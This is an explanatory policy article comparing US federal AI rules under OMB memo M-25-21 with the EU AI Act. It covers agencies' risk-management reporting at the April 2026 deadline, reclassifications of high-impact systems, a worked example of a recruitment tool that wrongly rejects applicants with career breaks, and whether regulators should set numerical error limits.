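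OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives agencies 30 days to report a waiver and requires them to publish a summary of it. M-25-21 has no provision for extensions, unlike the Biden administration memorandum it replaced.

M-25-21 still applied in the autumn of 2026. In August, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). This advice states that M-25-21 prevails wherever the two differ. In September, the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, recommended that the IRS follow OMB's requirements.

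### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the risk management practices in place or stop using the AI systems concerned. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is based on enquiries to 28 agencies and on their public inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
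| Labor | Reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, though its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Energy | Changed two Copilot products from high-impact to not high-impact |
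| Environmental Protection Agency | Changed a records system to not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Had published no update when FedScoop reported |

Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department waived the tool's independent review, although it had classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

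Agencies more often avoided the requirements by reclassifying a system. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 uses, of which 12%, or roughly 430, were high-impact. Agencies had presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then determined that they were not, which is about one in five of the two groups combined. Some of these reclassifications are probably right, since a general office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all.

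The Department of Homeland Security published its AI inventory update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had retired two high-impact tools. One screened résumés and had been in use only since January. The other, Hurricane Score, had been used since 2019 to rate, on a scale of one to five, how likely a person was to abscond during an immigration case. FedScoop mentions no error rate or test result behind either decision, so the retirements don't show that M-25-21 led ICE to identify a faulty system.

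ICE also moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the entries on its safeguards. Pilot status exempts the tool from most of the practices, provided its use really is limited. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased risk information it had already filled in, which the public needed to judge the downgrade.

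Inspectors general found weak records elsewhere. IRS staff reported that they had checked the data behind their AI systems, but four of the five cases the inspector general examined had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026. That amounts to a seven-month extension, although M-25-21 required the agency to discontinue any such use that lacked an assessment or a waiver. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general has since called for better classification.

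Even a complete inventory entry contains little information about how well a system works. OMB's form has nine risk fields for deployed high-impact uses. Seven are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the system before deployment. None of the nine requires an error rate or the limit the agency had set, so a system that failed a quarter of its tests could have the same answers as one that failed none.

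Homeland Security has since loosened its own rules. A directive that took effect in September lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the officer can't lawfully use them to avoid M-25-21's requirements. But some of the department's bans aren't in M-25-21, and Bowman points out that waiving a ban requires no independent review, public notice or end date.

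### One faulty recruitment tool under both sets of rules

Suppose that in 2028, after the duties have taken effect, a private company in the EU and a US federal agency both use the recruitment tool. At each, staff check 200 randomly chosen rejected applications and find that 24 of the applicants met the minimum requirements. The error rate is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 17%, compared with the 4.6% in the instructions.

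The tool had treated career breaks as missing experience. Of the 200 rejected applicants, 40 had taken a break of more than a year, and the tool had wrongly rejected 18 of them (45%). It had wrongly rejected only 6 of the other 160 (just under 4%). The developer's test missed the fault because only 2% of the people in it had taken a break, so they added less than one percentage point to the overall error rate.

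| | Company in the EU | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the tool | The company suspends it without undue delay | The agency follows its plan to discontinue use; M-25-21 sets no deadline |
| Telling the developer | The company, without undue delay | Not required, unless the contract requires it |
| Telling the authorities | The company informs the national market surveillance authority without undue delay | No specific duty to report the failure; OMB may learn of it from the annual inventory or by asking |
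| Repairing the tool | The developer immediately corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls it, and informs its other customers | The agency reduces the risk, or ceases use if it can't |
| Rejected applicants | The company must already have told them about the tool; they can ask for an explanation of the decision | The agency offers human review and an appeal, where appropriate |

If women take more career breaks, the fault may also amount to unlawful sex discrimination. In the EU it could then count as a "serious incident", because it would break a law that protects fundamental rights. The company would have to tell the developer immediately, and then the authority. The developer would have to report to the authority as soon as it found a probable link between the tool and the breach, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. It would also have to inform the authority before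 altering the tool in a way that might hide the cause.

The EU's rules do more to stop the same fault from affecting applicants elsewhere. The developer would tell other employers using the tool about it, whereas under M-25-21 nobody would have to tell a second federal agency, which could go on rejecting people with career breaks. Oddly, an agency that waives the pre-deployment test must inform OMB within 30 days, but an agency whose tool then fails has no such deadline. Neither set of rules requires the employer to find the people it wrongly rejected and reconsider them.

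In the EU, a company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. In the US, M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it and would have to rely on employment law instead.

**The agency might have classed the tool as not high-impact.** Kupor advises that AI screening is generally outside the definition if an official reviews the whole application and justifies the decision based on it. Just approving the tool's results is not enough. In the example, nobody reads the rejected applications, so the tool is high-impact. If the agency had claimed that officials were reading them, the 24 errors would suggest that the reviews weren't working, and Kupor's model wording commits an agency to reconsidering its classification if it finds such evidence.

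The advice is careful, but it exempts the tool only if officials still do the reading it was meant to save them. Reading 2,000 applications at ten minutes each would take about 333 hours, which agencies under pressure may not manage. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called human review untenable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions, but told FedScoop in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, with a large effect on who gets the job, and still be exempt from the safeguards.

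### Should the law set an error limit?

Neither the EU AI Act nor M-25-21 sets a maximum error rate or specifies how many outputs to check, who marks them or how certain the result must be. Of the seven parts of the policy assistant's stop rule, the EU AI Act supplies the action, the decision-maker and a loose deadline, while M-25-21 supplies only the action, so the organisation has to write the rest.

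The gap matters most when test results are inconclusive. With an error limit of 5%, for example, an employer that found 4 to 16 errors in 200 rejected applications couldn't tell whether the true rate exceeded the limit. Article 26 arguably favours suspension in that range, since the deployer needs only a reason to think there may be a risk. M-25-21 gives agencies no guidance on such results.

There are good reasons to let organisations set their own error limits. Different uses need different levels of accuracy, as IMDA reasoned when it left pass marks out of Singapore's Starter Kit. A developer could also meet a legal limit by narrowing its definition of an error. A fixed limit could even ban a tool that improves on current practice. If 15% of recruiters' rejections are wrong, a 5% limit would forbid a tool that is wrong in 10% of its rejections. M-25-21 sensibly addresses this by requiring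 agencies to compare the AI with their existing process.

The argument against letting organisations choose their own limits is that they usually want to use the system, while the people it may harm can't see the limit or the results. The developer of the recruitment tool could have set its limit at 15% and passed easily. An EU authority could object that 15% is not "appropriate", but the Act contains no figure it could cite. In the US, several agencies met the deadline partly by changing a system's label, which suggests how organisations use such discretion.

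Numerical thresholds can work in a narrow field. The US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The threshold is crude, especially for small groups, but falling below it prompted closer examination rather than an automatic ban, so employers could still explain their results.

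A similar approach would suit AI systems better than a single limit for all. For common, well-understood uses such as job screening, regulators could define what counts as an error and set trigger levels and a minimum sample. For other uses, the law could let the organisation set its own limit but require it to publish that limit before testing and the results afterwards. An employer could still tolerate 15% wrongful rejections, but it would have to tell its applicants.
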